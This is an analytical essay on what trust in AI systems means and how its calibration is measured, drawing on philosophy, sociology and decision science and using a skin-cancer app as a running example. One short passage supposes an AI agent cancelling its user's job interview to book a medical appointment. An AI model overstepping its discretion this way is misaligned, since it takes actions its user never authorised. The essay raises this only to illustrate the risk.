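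A probability cannot capture what Möllering calls suspension. If a woman thinks a spot is 97% likely to be harmless, suspension concerns what she does with the remaining 3%. Measuring the probability may also change it. Frederiksen's interviewee Yvonne stopped trusting the stranger who had given her a lift as soon as she thought about what might happen. A researcher who asks a user how likely an app is to be wrong may prompt the same kind of thinking.

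### Probabilities that nobody knows

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished between risk, which people can measure, and uncertainty, which they cannot. A champagne maker knows roughly what share of his bottles will burst, though not which ones, so he can treat the breakage as a cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no such figure, because his situation is too unusual for him to count how often similar decisions have succeeded.

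Much of the trust between people resembles the manufacturer's decision. These parents have never left their child with this babysitter, and they have no figures on how often such arrangements go wrong. Someone who doesn't know p and has no way to find it seems unable to apply Coleman's inequality. The difficulty is worse if, as Luhmann holds, the future is open and people could not even list everything that might happen. Frederiksen notes that many writers on trust instead assume that people know the possible outcomes and are unsure only how likely each one is.

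Knight's distinction weakens Williamson's objection, because the kind of calculation Williamson describes requires known outcomes and probabilities. Where people lack these, calculation is not enough and they need another basis for acting, which could be trust. This supports keeping the term "trust", but seems to weaken the case for expressing trust as a probability.

Defenders of the number usually argue that subjective probabilities do not require known frequencies. In the 1920s, the British philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed measuring the strength of a belief by the bets a person would accept. This amounts to using Coleman's inequality backwards, to infer p from the stakes. If a mother is just willing to risk £9 to win £1 on the babysitter being punctual, her p is 9/(9 + 1), or 0.9, even if she has never thought of a number. She does not need to list everything that could delay the babysitter,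 as long as she can tell afterwards whether the babysitter was on time.

But people do not always behave as if they had one definite probability in mind. Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, described the classic case in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mixture. Many people would rather bet on a ball drawn from the first urn, whichever colour wins. Preferring the first urn when red wins suggests that they think the chance of red in the second is below one half, and preferring it when black wins suggests the same about black. The two chances must add up to 1, so no single probability fits both choices.

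A probability therefore has to come with some measure of how well founded it is. A neighbour's kind remark and a thousand checked verdicts might both lead someone to say "90%", but a single bad experience should change the first estimate much more than the second. A range can express this difference. If the parents can only say that p lies between 0.7 and 0.97, Coleman's inequality still gives an answer when the threshold is 0.5 or 0.99, but not when it is 0.9, which lies inside the range. They could narrow the range by asking for references, but this takes time. Castelfranchi and Falcone advise people to stop looking for evidence when more of it would not improve the decision enough to be worthwhile.

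Knight was therefore right that many decisions to trust involve no known probability, but people can still expect a good outcome more or less strongly. The skin app resembles the champagne maker's bottles more than the babysitter does, because it gives the same kind of verdict thousands of times and doctors can later check many of those verdicts. But the woman is deciding about only one spot, and she has to ask whether it resembles the ones doctors checked.

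### What calibration needs

We can ask whether someone's trust matches a system's performance only if part of that trust is an expectation that comes in degrees and that outcomes can confirm or refute. An attitude that is either present or absent cannot match the performance of a system that is right 95 times in 100. If trust were only a surrender to a shared rhythm, or only a readiness to take someone at their word, we could not use an error rate to show that there was too much of it. Trust may still include more than a probability.

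A single outcome is not enough to assess a forecast. If the woman gives a verdict a 90% chance of being right and it turns out wrong, she may still have judged well. But if she says "90%" about a hundred verdicts and only 60 are right, she has expected too much. Methods for scoring such forecasts work even if she also suspends her doubts or likes the company.

Castelfranchi and Falcone distinguish two mistakes that can lead to the same behaviour. Some people expect more of someone than he deserves, while others judge him correctly but accept too much risk. Suppose again that an app's "harmless" verdicts are right 95 times in 100. One user believes they are right 999 times in 1,000. He considers a missed melanoma 500 times as bad as a wasted afternoon, so his threshold is about 0.998, and he stays at home. Another user knows the true figure but considers a missed melanoma only ten times as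 bad, so her threshold is about 0.91, and she stays at home too. Only the first user trusts the app more than its performance warrants. He would see a doctor if he learned the true figure, but she already knows it.

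## Can people trust a machine, or only rely on it?

Many philosophers think people can trust other people but can only rely on machines. The error rate of a skin app can show that someone expects too much of the app, but these philosophers would deny that it can show she trusts the app too much.

### Betrayal and disappointment

This view goes back to the moral philosopher Annette Baier. In *Trust and Antitrust*, Baier (1986) imagines a local shop where somebody has poisoned some of the food. Customers may have no choice but to keep buying there, and they can rely on poisoners' fear of new security guards to keep the food safe. Baier thinks that trust depends instead on other people's good will. As a first approximation, she defines it as "accepted vulnerability to another's possible but not expected ill will".

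Baier also argues that trust and reliance fail differently. People who trust "can be betrayed, or at least let down, and not just disappointed". The philosopher Immanuel Kant's neighbours, for example, relied on his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, he might have disappointed them, but he would not have let them down, because he had never agreed to be their clock.

Relying on someone's good will is different from trusting them. The philosopher Richard Holton pointed out in 1994 that a con man relies on his victims' good will without trusting them. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, mentions Onora O'Neill's objection that a patient may trust a doctor for her professionalism without expecting good will from her. Holton dropped good will from his account of trust but kept betrayal. For him, to trust someone is to rely on them and be ready to feel betrayed if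 they fail. A driver may be angry when her car breaks down, but she does not feel betrayed, as she might if a friend let her down. Katherine Hawley later traced this feeling to commitments. She argued that we trust people to do something if we believe they have committed themselves to it and rely on them to keep that commitment. Cohen defines trust in much the same way.

*Trust, Reliance and the Participant Stance* argues, against Baier and Holton, that trust cannot be a kind of reliance, because only reliance responds to practical reasons. For example, a shortage of dermatologists gives the woman a practical reason to go by the app's verdict, but no further reason to think the verdict is correct.

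### Expectations people revise and expectations they keep

Luhmann's sociology of law helps explain why betrayal differs from disappointment. When an expectation fails, people can change it, or they can keep it and insist that someone else was in the wrong. Luhmann called an expectation cognitive if people are prepared to revise it, and normative if they are prepared to keep it. "Predictive" is a clearer word than "cognitive", because cognitive expectations are beliefs about what will happen.

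People often expect an event in both senses: they predict that it will happen and think that it ought to. Suppose a babysitter has promised to come at seven. The parents think she will probably be on time, and they also think she ought to be. After she has been late three times, they may book their taxi for half past seven, because they have revised their prediction. They still think she ought to come at seven, which is why they complain.

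Only predictive expectations can match or fail to match a success rate. If half the drivers in a town ignore a zebra crossing, a pedestrian who expects nine in ten to stop is badly mistaken, and she could find this out by counting the cars that stop. But if she thinks that all drivers ought to stop, the number who drive on doesn't make her wrong, and it would make no sense for her to decide that drivers ought to stop half the time.

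Normative expectations can still be unjustified. Kant's neighbours would have had no right to complain if he overslept. We could establish that only by asking what Kant owed them, not by checking how often he was punctual. Luhmann thought that the law helps people keep their normative expectations. A cheated customer can go on expecting honesty from shopkeepers if a court takes her side.

The English word "trust" covers both kinds of expectation. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange (2025), in *Enriching Moral Perspectives on AI*, note that it can be translated as the Yoruba word "gbekele", which means dependability, or the Tswana word "tshepa", which means an expectation that others will behave responsibly. A skin app can be dependable, but it is much less clear that it can behave responsibly.

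### The case against trusting AI

In 2019, an expert group set up by the European Commission recommended that people establish a relationship of trust with AI. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues that this is a mistake. Ryan distinguishes rational, affective and normative accounts of trust. On the rational account, people trust when they have good grounds to expect success, much as in Coleman's bet. AI systems can meet this standard, but Ryan thinks it describes only reliance. AI systems do not meet the standards of the other two accounts. The affective account requires the trusted party to have feelings or motives towards the person who trusts, and the normative account requires that others can hold that party responsible.

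The argument holds if trust requires the possibility of betrayal and only someone with motives or obligations can betray. But under Lee and See's definition, the woman can trust an app, so the dispute is partly about what "trust" means.

Ryan's *In AI We Trust* also warns of practical harms: calling AI trustworthy undermines the value of trust between people, encourages us to see machines as human, and diverts responsibility from those who develop and use them. The last worry is the most serious. If an app misses a melanoma and everyone discusses whether the app deserved trust, nobody may ask why the company released it. But people can call an app trustworthy, meaning that it performs well, and still hold the company to account. Whether the word distracts them from doing so is an empirical question that a conceptual argument cannot settle.

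Sociologists have raised similar objections about robots. Wacquez, Zibetti and colleagues (2025), in *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance?*, list four conditions of trust between people that robots do not meet:

- Reciprocity: both sides enter a relationship that changes what each may do.
- Betrayal: the trusted party could take advantage of the person who trusts.
- Submission to another's judgement: the person who trusts gives the other discretion and stops acting as the judge of what he does.
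- Claims: each side can demand certain behaviour from the other. It would be odd to tell a robot to treat you as you deserve.

The four conditions are not equally convincing. Mayer and colleagues' definition of trust does not require reciprocity, and parents can trust a surgeon who has never thought about whether to trust them. Wacquez and colleagues also write that betrayal involves an intention to harm, which is too strict. Lafontaine, for instance, betrayed his publisher friend after saying that he did not want to harm him. On judgement, the woman defers to the app about her spot more completely than she would to most people, because she cannot check its answer. The condition about claims is the hardest to reject, because if the app is wrong, she can stop using it but cannot demand anything of it.

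### Trusting a rope

Nguyen thinks philosophers since Baier have overlooked a kind of trust people can have in objects. In one of his examples, a novice rock climber knows that modern ropes do not break in normal use but still worries about hers halfway up a wall. She relies on the rope completely, but she does not yet trust it. Nguyen describes a training method in which climbers repeatedly jump off just above their last anchor point until they get bored, then climb a little higher and do it again. Eventually they stop thinking about the rope and can concentrate on the climb.

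To trust something in this sense is to have an attitude of not questioning that it will do its job. Nguyen divides this attitude into two dispositions. A climber who trusts her rope accepts straight away that it will hold, and she tends to brush aside questions about whether it will. A strong enough reason, such as a visible cut in the rope, can still make her reconsider. She can trust her rope and still have doubts about ropes in general, just as a researcher who studies how often people misremember things can trust her own memory of what she had for breakfast.

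After another driver hit his car head-on, Nguyen noticed how this attitude differs from a favourable judgement. He relied on other drivers as much as before and thought no worse of their intentions, but he could no longer stop worrying about them. This resembles the loss of what Möllering calls suspension, although he was writing about trust between people.

Nguyen also argues that objects can betray us, or at least that we can reasonably feel something very close to betrayal. He quotes a woman who felt betrayed by the ground after an earthquake. He thinks this happens because people make some objects part of how they act and think, much like their own hands or memory. When a car's steering suddenly fails, the driver feels that part of herself has stopped obeying her. A collapsing bookshelf is merely annoying, because nobody had made it part of themselves. He adds that bad weather disappoints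 farmers but does not make them feel betrayed.

This shows that people can do more than rely on a machine. By her tenth spot, the woman has probably stopped questioning the app's verdicts, and she may feel shocked and let down if one turns out to be wrong. But Nguyen presents the unquestioning attitude as one form of trust, alongside trust in people, and does not claim that objects deserve moral criticism. Ryan could accept most of this and still insist that the app has no obligations to her.

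Trust in Nguyen's sense is also narrower than a positive expectation. Like Möllering, he would not yet say that a woman trusts the app if she follows its verdict but keeps worrying about it. Lee and See's broader definition is more useful for comparing trust with performance, because two people can both think a verdict is 95% likely to be right even if only one has stopped questioning it.

Nguyen's examples also suggest that feeling betrayed is a poor test of whether anyone has done wrong. People can feel betrayed by the ground, which has no obligations, and feel nothing when a company breaks a promise they never read. A better test is whether they would be justified in complaining, and against whom.

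### The people behind the app

A natural reply to Ryan is that people who say they trust an app really trust its makers. Nguyen attributes a view like this to the philosopher Sanford Goldberg, who thinks that a user let down by a phone is really blaming the company that made it. Nguyen gives two reasons why this view is incomplete. Developers often do not understand how their machine-learning systems work, so trust in the developers does not cover everything the systems do. And a climber deciding whether to trust an old rope has to ask what has happened to that particular rope, because even a rope from an admirable manufacturer can wear out.

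Users who only want to know how often an app is right still have to trust people. *Trust and AI*, a set of lecture slides (Kaminski, 2023), starts from the philosopher David Hume's view that we can judge how far to believe someone by how often they have told the truth. We can judge a classifier the same way, by dividing the number of correct answers by the total. But few users can count these answers themselves, so they learn the figure from experts, who may disagree, work carelessly or commit fraud. If a company states on its website that 95 in 100 "harmless" verdicts are correct, the reliability of the woman's expectation depends on the people who did the counting.

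In *Transparency and the Black Box Problem*, von Eschenbach (2021) calls transparency a necessary condition for trust, but he thinks current methods do little to make complex models less opaque to most people. He therefore proposes increasing trust in AI by improving the institutions and practices in which people use it, so that the whole setting is worthy of trust and not just the system itself.

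For a skin app, this could mean that an independent laboratory tests it on many skin tones, doctors report the melanomas it misses, and a regulator can take it off the market. Users could benefit from these checks without understanding the classifier. It is less clear that transparency is necessary for trust. Patients trust dermatologists without observing their thinking, and dermatologists cannot always say how they recognised a melanoma. Patients rely on medical training, licences and the option to complain, which are the kind of surroundings von Eschenbach wants for AI.

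However, good institutions do not make every app accurate. An honest company can pass a careful inspection and still sell a classifier that fails on an unusual kind of melanoma. Institutions make such failures rarer and easier to find, and they give people someone to complain to.

### Trust that runs both ways

Cornelius Ewuoso argued in 2023 that trust is reciprocal in Afro-communitarian thought, according to a survey paper by Amugongo and colleagues. The person who trusts is optimistic that the other will act with good will and do what she expects, and he shows that he is willing to do it. She does not have to be certain that he is competent, as long as she believes that he will act in her interest and try to meet her expectations. Trust also sets moral standards for how each should treat the other, which makes the trusted person vulnerable too.

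The people who make an app can take part in such a relationship, though the app itself cannot. Amugongo, Asino and Bidwell (2026), in *Beyond Abstract Compliance*, draw on Ubuntu, an African philosophy in which people become persons through their relationships with others. They argue that anyone who uses an AI system enters indirect relationships with its developers, the organisations that deploy it, and lawmakers. Designers who encourage users to depend too much on a system violate norms of respect and honesty. Developers should therefore work with communities over a long time and record whom they consulted and how the system reflects those people's values.

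*Beyond Abstract Compliance* argues that meeting legal, ethical and technical standards is not enough to make an AI system trustworthy. It describes trust as something people do or experience together, and adds that people who have suffered surveillance or discrimination may have good reason to distrust a system that complies with every standard. This usefully corrects the idea that distrust must be a misunderstanding. But how often an app misses melanomas on dark skin does not depend on anyone's relationship with the developers, though a relationship can help developers learn that they should measure this problem and give them a reason to fix it.

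Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange surveyed attitudes to AI and trust among 157 people who had grown up in 25 African countries. 119 agreed that AI systems would benefit everyone in society, but respondents were less trusting of systems that used data about people. They often put communal relations above individual freedoms, and many gave words such as "reliability" a relational meaning. Most had links with workshops on trust and AI in Namibia or Ghana, and 90% had university degrees, so the results give some idea of what people working with AI think, but little idea of what most Africans think.

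For medical decisions, the reciprocal account probably gives too little weight to competence, since a caring developer can still build a poor classifier. But it explains well why a good error rate may not satisfy a user, who may also want the developers to listen if she reports a mistake.

### Systems that state commitments

The skin app displays one word, but a conversational assistant may reply, "I'll check for cancelled appointments every morning and let you know." If the assistant has access to the clinic's booking page, it may then do so. The woman's reliance on this reply looks like trust in Hawley's sense, because the reply seems to be a commitment.

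A person who makes a commitment becomes answerable for keeping it. If she fails, she may owe an apology or compensation, and others may think less of her. An assistant can produce the words of an apology, but it is hard to see what it would mean for the assistant to owe one. When an assistant says it will do something, its statement is still useful as evidence about what it will do. If assistants carried out 60 of every 100 checks they announced, users should expect an announced check to happen about 60% of the time. This expectation is predictive, and researchers could test it like any other prediction.

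Users may well form normative expectations too. Wacquez and colleagues report that, in several studies, people often expected robots to follow norms and reacted to violations much as they would with a human, although they saw failures of competence and of integrity somewhat differently. Robotics researchers class a robot's broken promises as violations of integrity, separate from failures of ability. Many of these experiments used scripted scenarios, often shown as online videos, so we can learn little from them about someone who has used an assistant every day for months. Even if such a user felt betrayed, that would not mean the assistant had owed her anything.

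She may still have a justified complaint against the company. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had wrongly told him that he could apply for a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

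Systems that act for their users raise a further problem because, unlike a classifier that only labels photographs, they have some discretion and can overstep it. Baier thought that trusting someone usually means letting them decide how to look after something we care about. They can go wrong by doing too much, like the babysitter in her example who paints the nursery purple. Likewise, an AI agent looking for a dermatologist's appointment might cancel its user's job interview to make room for one.

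Agents therefore resemble trusted people more closely than the skin app does. Users have to predict how an agent will interpret instructions in situations nobody mentioned, and an accuracy figure for one narrow task will not help much. Being harder to predict does not give an agent obligations. If future systems had motives of their own, Ryan's claim that AI lacks them would be wrong, but we would still have to ask whether anyone could hold such a system responsible.

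### Performance and conduct

Suppose the app labels a melanoma harmless. Perhaps the company had tested the app carefully, published its error rate and advised users to see a doctor about any spot that changed. Or perhaps the company knew that the app often failed on dark skin and kept this secret. In both cases, the user should expect less of the app if she learns that it fails more often than she thought. But she has this complaint against the people who run it only if the company hid the problem.

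Users can expect a system to perform in a certain way, and they can demand that the people behind it test it properly, report honestly and help when something goes wrong. They can demand this even if they predict that those people won't do it. If nine in ten companies concealed their error rates, users would be right to expect concealment, but they could still rightly object to it.

In everyday life, people may not distinguish these expectations. Amugongo, Bidwell and Mwatukange quote the view that trust in people, organisations, AI systems and data "cannot be teased apart in practice". After a failure, however, people often have to separate them, because a system that needs repair calls for a different response from a company that lied.

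An explanation of an output mainly informs expectations about performance. A coloured-in shadow gives the woman a reason to doubt one verdict, and Kaminski describes a medical case in which a readable model revealed a more general fault. The computer scientist Rich Caruana and his colleagues had trained models on data from 15,000 patients to predict who was at high risk from pneumonia. A neural network was the most accurate, but a simpler model made of readable rules had learned to rate patients with asthma as low risk, which meant they could be treated at home. Fewer of these patients had died in the data because hospitals had watched them especially closely. Caruana reasoned that the network had probably learned the same pattern, along with others that nobody could see, so he did not want to use it on patients.

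The researchers learned from the readable rule how the model was likely to fail, but a patient could not have used it to tell whether the researchers would act on this knowledge or keep quiet about it. She would need evidence of their conduct from test reports, inspections or how they had dealt with earlier mistakes.

Giving an explanation is part of a company's conduct, so users can demand honesty. If a company shows the woman written reasons that it knows have nothing to do with how the classifier produced its result, it has misled her even if the spot is harmless.

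## What does it mean for trust in an AI system to be calibrated?

The American sociologist Bernard Barber, who published *The Logic and Limits of Trust* in 1983, counted expectations about both performance and conduct as trust between people. Lee and See quote two of these expectations. One is of "technically competent role performance", as when patients expect a surgeon to know how to operate. The other is that people with certain responsibilities will put others' interests above their own, as when patients expect a surgeon not to recommend an operation just because it pays well. Calibration concerns the expectation of competence, which, like other predictive expectations, can match or differ from a success rate.

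In 1987, Bonnie Muir applied accounts of trust between people, including Barber's, to computer systems that help people make decisions, and recommended ways to calibrate users' trust in them. Kraus (2019), in *The more you know*, credits Muir with the idea that calibrated trust "corresponds exactly" to what a system can do and how it performs. Kraus adds that misuse and disuse are then absent, which goes too far. Suppose an app's "harmless" verdicts are right 95 times in 100 and a user expects exactly that. If she follows 100 of them, about five will still be wrong.

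### Calibration, resolution and specificity

Lee and See distinguish three ways in which trust can fit a system or fail to fit it.

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's capabilities. Lee and See draw a graph with capability on one axis and trust on the other, so that good calibration is a diagonal line. Trust above the line is overtrust. Lee and See call everything below it "distrust", but that word is rather strong for someone who expects a system to be right 90% of the time when it is right 95% of the time.

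Resolution is how precisely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An app might be right about almost every pale, flat mole but much less often about dark, irregular ones. A user whose trust has poor resolution trusts both kinds of verdict about equally.

Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the system or a particular time. A user's trust has functional specificity if, for example, she trusts an app to measure a spot but not to classify it. Her trust has temporal specificity if it changes when the system does, such as after an update.

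Lee and See's diagonal assumes that trust and capability share a scale. If a user rates her trust at 5 out of 7 and the system is right 80% of the time, nobody can say whether the two match. Researchers can solve this problem by asking her how likely the system is to be right and comparing her answer with its success rate.

### Scoring what users expect

Weather forecasters can make this comparison with the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950. The score is the average, over many forecasts, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better. A user who gives an answer an 80% chance of being right scores 0.2² = 0.04 if it is right and 0.8² = 0.64 if it is wrong.

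Suppose a system answers 100 questions. It is right in 48 of 50 easy cases and 32 of 50 hard ones, so it is right 80 times in all. User A expects 80% everywhere and scores

(80 × 0.04 + 20 × 0.64)/100 = 0.16.

User B can tell the easy cases from the hard ones and expects 96% accuracy on the easy cases and 64% on the hard ones. Her average score is 0.0384 on the easy cases and 0.2304 on the hard ones, or 0.1344 overall. User C expects 90% accuracy on every case and scores (80 × 0.01 + 20 × 0.81)/100 = 0.17.

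Another American meteorologist, Allan Murphy, showed in 1973 how to divide the score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + base uncertainty.

To calculate them, one groups the cases by what the user expected.

- Calibration error is the average squared gap between the success rate she expected in a group and the actual one. C expected 90% and got 80%, so C's calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01.
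- Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's success rate and the overall rate. B's two groups have success rates of 96% and 64%, each 16 points from 80%, so B's resolution is 0.16² = 0.0256.
- Base uncertainty depends only on how often the system is right. Here it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, whoever the user is.

A better forecast should lead to better decisions, but how much better depends on how well the user does without the system. Suppose each user alone is right 75% of the time, on both easy and hard cases, and follows the system only when it seems more likely to be right than she is. A and C then always follow it and make 80 correct decisions. B follows it on the easy cases, getting 48 right, and relies on herself for the hard ones, getting 37.5 right on average, for a total of 85.5.

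The table adds two more users, D and E.

| User | Expects on easy / hard cases | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Correct decisions in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% / 80% | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | 80 |
| B | 96% / 64% | 0 | 0.0256 | 0.1344 | 85.5 |
| C | 90% / 90% | 0.01 | 0 | 0.17 | 80 |
| D | 86% / 54% | 0.01 | 0.0256 | 0.1444 | 85.5 |
| E | 64% / 96% | 0.1024 | 0.0256 | 0.2368 | 69.5 |

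A's expectation matches the system's average exactly, but A does no better than C, who expects too much. D's expectation is ten points too low in every case, yet D has a better Brier score than A and makes more correct decisions. Anyone who compared only averages would conclude that A trusts the system the right amount and D trusts it too little.

E also expects 80% accuracy on average, but is wrong about which cases are hard for the system. E follows the system on the hard cases and ignores it on the easy ones, and so makes fewer correct decisions than someone who never looked at it. This mistake is possible in practice because a case that is hard for a machine may not look hard to a person.

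So matching the average is not enough. Visser and colleagues make a related point about users who trust too much. Lowering their trust in general would reduce useful reliance along with over-reliance. These users need some way to recognise when it would be wrong to rely on the system.

Calibration still matters when an error moves a user's expectation past the point where her decision changes. A user who expected 70% everywhere would have the same calibration error as C but would ignore the system and make only 75 correct decisions. When some mistakes are worse than others, as with a missed melanoma, Coleman's threshold determines that point.

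Resolution can also be useless. Suppose B, working alone, were right in 90% of the easy cases and 60% of the hard ones. She would still average 75%, but the system would now be better than her on both kinds of case, so she would always follow it, as A does, and make 80 correct decisions.

Murphy's resolution differs slightly from Lee and See's. It measures whether a user separates cases with different success rates, even if she expects more success where the rate is lower, so E has as much of it as B in the table. A user who expected 81% success on easy cases and 79% on hard ones would also have the full 0.0256, although her trust hardly varies. Lee and See would say that her trust has poor resolution. In the Brier score, the problem appears as a calibration error of 0.0225.

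### Trust that is right by accident

A may expect 80% because she has read a careful test report, or because she likes the system's typeface and guessed. Her Brier score is the same in both cases, but Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) argue in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* that the reason for her expectation matters.

"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" argues that a user's trust in a system is always trust that it will keep a particular "contract", an idea drawn from Hawley's work on commitments. A contract can be any behaviour the user counts on. She may trust a skin app to label spots correctly but not to keep her photographs private, and she may trust its labels only for pictures taken in daylight. The system is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep that contract. She trusts the system if she perceives it as able to do so and accepts being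 vulnerable to what it does.

Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trusting a model to be correct means having access to the patterns that separate its correct answers from its wrong ones. They imagine a model that chooses between two answers and is right half the time. An explanation then reveals that it is much more likely to be right about some groups of people than about others. The model is no more accurate than before, but users can now tell when to believe it. For instance, if it were right in 90% of one half of the cases and 10% of the other half, a user who learned this could improve her Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09. Trust in this sense is close to resolution, though people also use "trust that the system is correct" to mean a simple belief that it is usually right.

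On this account, trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it. Well-funded projects tend to have both polished user interfaces and good models, so users who trust systems with polished interfaces will often be right. But if someone secretly made the model worse, those users would trust it just as much, so their trust is unwarranted even if the model is excellent and never fails.

The same test applies to a published figure. A woman may expect a skin app to be right 95% of the time because an independent laboratory measured its accuracy. Her trust is warranted, since a worse app would have received a lower figure. If she instead relies on a company that would print "95%" whatever the tests found, her trust is unwarranted, even if the app is right 95% of the time.

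Trust can be warranted without being calibrated, or calibrated without being warranted, although Jacovi and colleagues note that people sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated". The woman who believes the company's invented figure may have calibrated trust by luck. Now suppose that C has read an accurate report and always adds ten points to the reported success rate. C's trust is warranted because it rises and falls with the system's performance, but it is never calibrated. The cause of trust matters when the system changes. If its success rate dropped to 60%, an accurate report would lead C to expect 70%, while someone who trusted the typeface would still expect 80%.

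Jacovi and colleagues propose an experiment to find out how much of people's trust is warranted. Researchers measure trust, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. Under this proposal, a larger change in trust means that more of the trust was warranted. The experiment is a good idea, but the size of that change is a poor measure of warranted trust. A user whose expectation of success falls from 95% to 30% when the success rate falls from 95% to 90% has reacted to a real decline but overreacted. Researchers should therefore compare the change in trust with the change in performance. They also have to give users a fair chance to notice the change in performance, because even a sensible user cannot react to a change she has no evidence of.

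Warranted trust can have two sources. One is the way the system reaches its answers, which gives intrinsic trust. A user gains this trust if she understands the system's true reasoning and it fits her prior idea of how such a question should be decided. Jacovi and colleagues compare this to trusting a doctor who supports her claims with respectable studies. So even a very simple model cannot give intrinsic trust to someone who doesn't know what good reasoning about the question looks like. Made-up reasons that a language model generates after the fact cannot give intrinsic trust either.

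Extrinsic trust comes from what the system does, as when patients trust a doctor with a long record of correct diagnoses. The evidence may be an expert's opinion or the system's results, either in everyday use or on test cases. Users have to trust the evaluation as well as the system. Test cases have to resemble the cases in which people will use the system, and the measure of success has to fit the contract. For example, a high overall success rate does not show that an app works equally well on all skin tones.

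Jacovi and colleagues reserve the word "trust" for systems to which users attribute intentions, and say that people merely rely on other machines. This restriction is harder to accept than the rest of their account, because their test for warranted trust doesn't require it. The test works just as well for a user who regards the skin app as a kind of thermometer.

### What people say and what they do

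Most experiments use neither Brier scores nor this causal test. The simplest alternative is to ask people how much they trust the system. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked participants to rate four statements from 1 to 7, including "In my opinion, the AI is trustworthy" and "I trust the AI to keep my best interests in mind", and treated the answers as a single measure of trust. In Barber's terms, this measure combines competence with a duty to others. A participant may think a program is good at its task but find it absurd that it could have her interests in mind, and we could not tell from any success rate whether her combined score was too high.

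Answers to such questions also predict behaviour only moderately well. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its recommendations, so their answers accounted for about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Some gap is to be expected if trust influences reliance without determining it, but the gap means researchers cannot use a questionnaire in place of observing what people do.

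Jacovi and colleagues add that questionnaires don't measure trust if participants have nothing at stake. They looked at seven text datasets that researchers commonly use to study explanations of language systems. Only two or three had tasks in which mistakes could have bad consequences and which took enough effort, roughly a few minutes of reading, for people to depend on the system's help.

Researchers who prefer behavioural measures of trust often count how many of a user's final decisions agree with the system's advice. But users would often have reached the same answer without the advice. Suppose the questions have yes-or-no answers, the system is right 80% of the time, the user is right 75% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will agree in 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of cases before the user sees any advice. Whether a high rate of agreement is good also depends on how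 often the advice is right.

### Measuring appropriate reliance

To separate influence from coincidence, Schemmer and colleagues have each participant decide alone, see the advice, and then decide again. They leave out cases in which the first decision and the advice agree, since nobody can tell whom the participant relied on. From the remaining cases, they calculate two figures:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the participant was wrong at first and the advice was right. It is the share in which she changed to the right answer.
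- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which she was right at first and the advice was wrong. It is the share in which she kept her answer.

Someone who always follows the system has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who never follows it has the reverse, so researchers need both figures. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that explanations with examples led to a higher RAIR than explanations that highlighted input features, but to a lower RSR than no explanation. Reporting only RAIR would have made the examples look like a clear success.

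Schemmer and colleagues admit that a perfect score on both RAIR and RSR is probably out of reach. The worked example shows why. If B's mistakes are unrelated to the system's, then in 100 yes-or-no cases there will be 20 where the system is right and she is wrong. She changes her answer in the 12 of these that are easy, so her RAIR is 0.6. There will be 15 where the system is wrong and she is right, and she keeps her answer in 13.5 of these on average, so her RSR is 0.9. B makes the best possible use of knowing which cases are easy, yet by her RAIR she still appears to under-rely in two out of five of the cases where only the system is right.

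RSR and RAIR need to be read together, because a high RSR can mean either that people recognise wrong advice or that they rarely change their minds. In their own experiment, Schemmer and colleagues asked people whether hotel reviews were fake. When the system gave no explanations, RSR was about 72% and RAIR about 30%. Participants therefore accepted wrong advice about 28% of the time and right advice about 30% of the time, which suggests that they tended to keep their first answer whether the advice was right or wrong. Schemmer and colleagues instead infer from the high RSR that participants could recognise wrong advice, and from the low RAIR that they under-relied on the system.

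Schemmer and colleagues chose the reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time, while participants alone were right in about 55% of cases. Anyone who could not tell good advice from bad would therefore have done best to ignore all of it.

A single rate of appropriate reliance, which combines following right advice and rejecting wrong advice, can rise even if people get no better at telling the two apart. If a system is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often, such as a friendlier typeface, will raise the rate. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that written explanations raised this rate by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but it found no evidence that they helped people tell right advice from wrong.

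### Measuring what is lost

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to judging reliance case by case. They note that in earlier experiments, people with AI advice often do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet researchers who look at individual decisions find that most of the loss comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests that people should follow it less. Counting cases also treats all mistakes alike, although following a system that was nearly as likely to be right as the user is a smaller mistake than following one that was much less likely to be right.

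They propose comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who sees the case, the person's own answer and the AI's answer, and then chooses between the two answers in the way that gives the best expected result. Three quantities matter:

- The baseline is the result of always following whichever is better on average, the person or the AI.
- The benchmark is the ideal decision-maker's result.
- The reliance level is how often someone chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own.

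In the worked example, the baseline is 80, because the system is better on average. If the only useful information is whether a case is easy or hard, the benchmark is B's 85.5. B follows the system in 13.5 of the 35 cases out of 100 where they disagree, so the appropriate reliance level is about 39%.

Guo and colleagues then divide a person's shortfall into two parts. Reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely. To find it, they work out how well the ideal decision-maker would do if she had to follow the AI as often as the person did. Any remaining shortfall is discrimination loss, which comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

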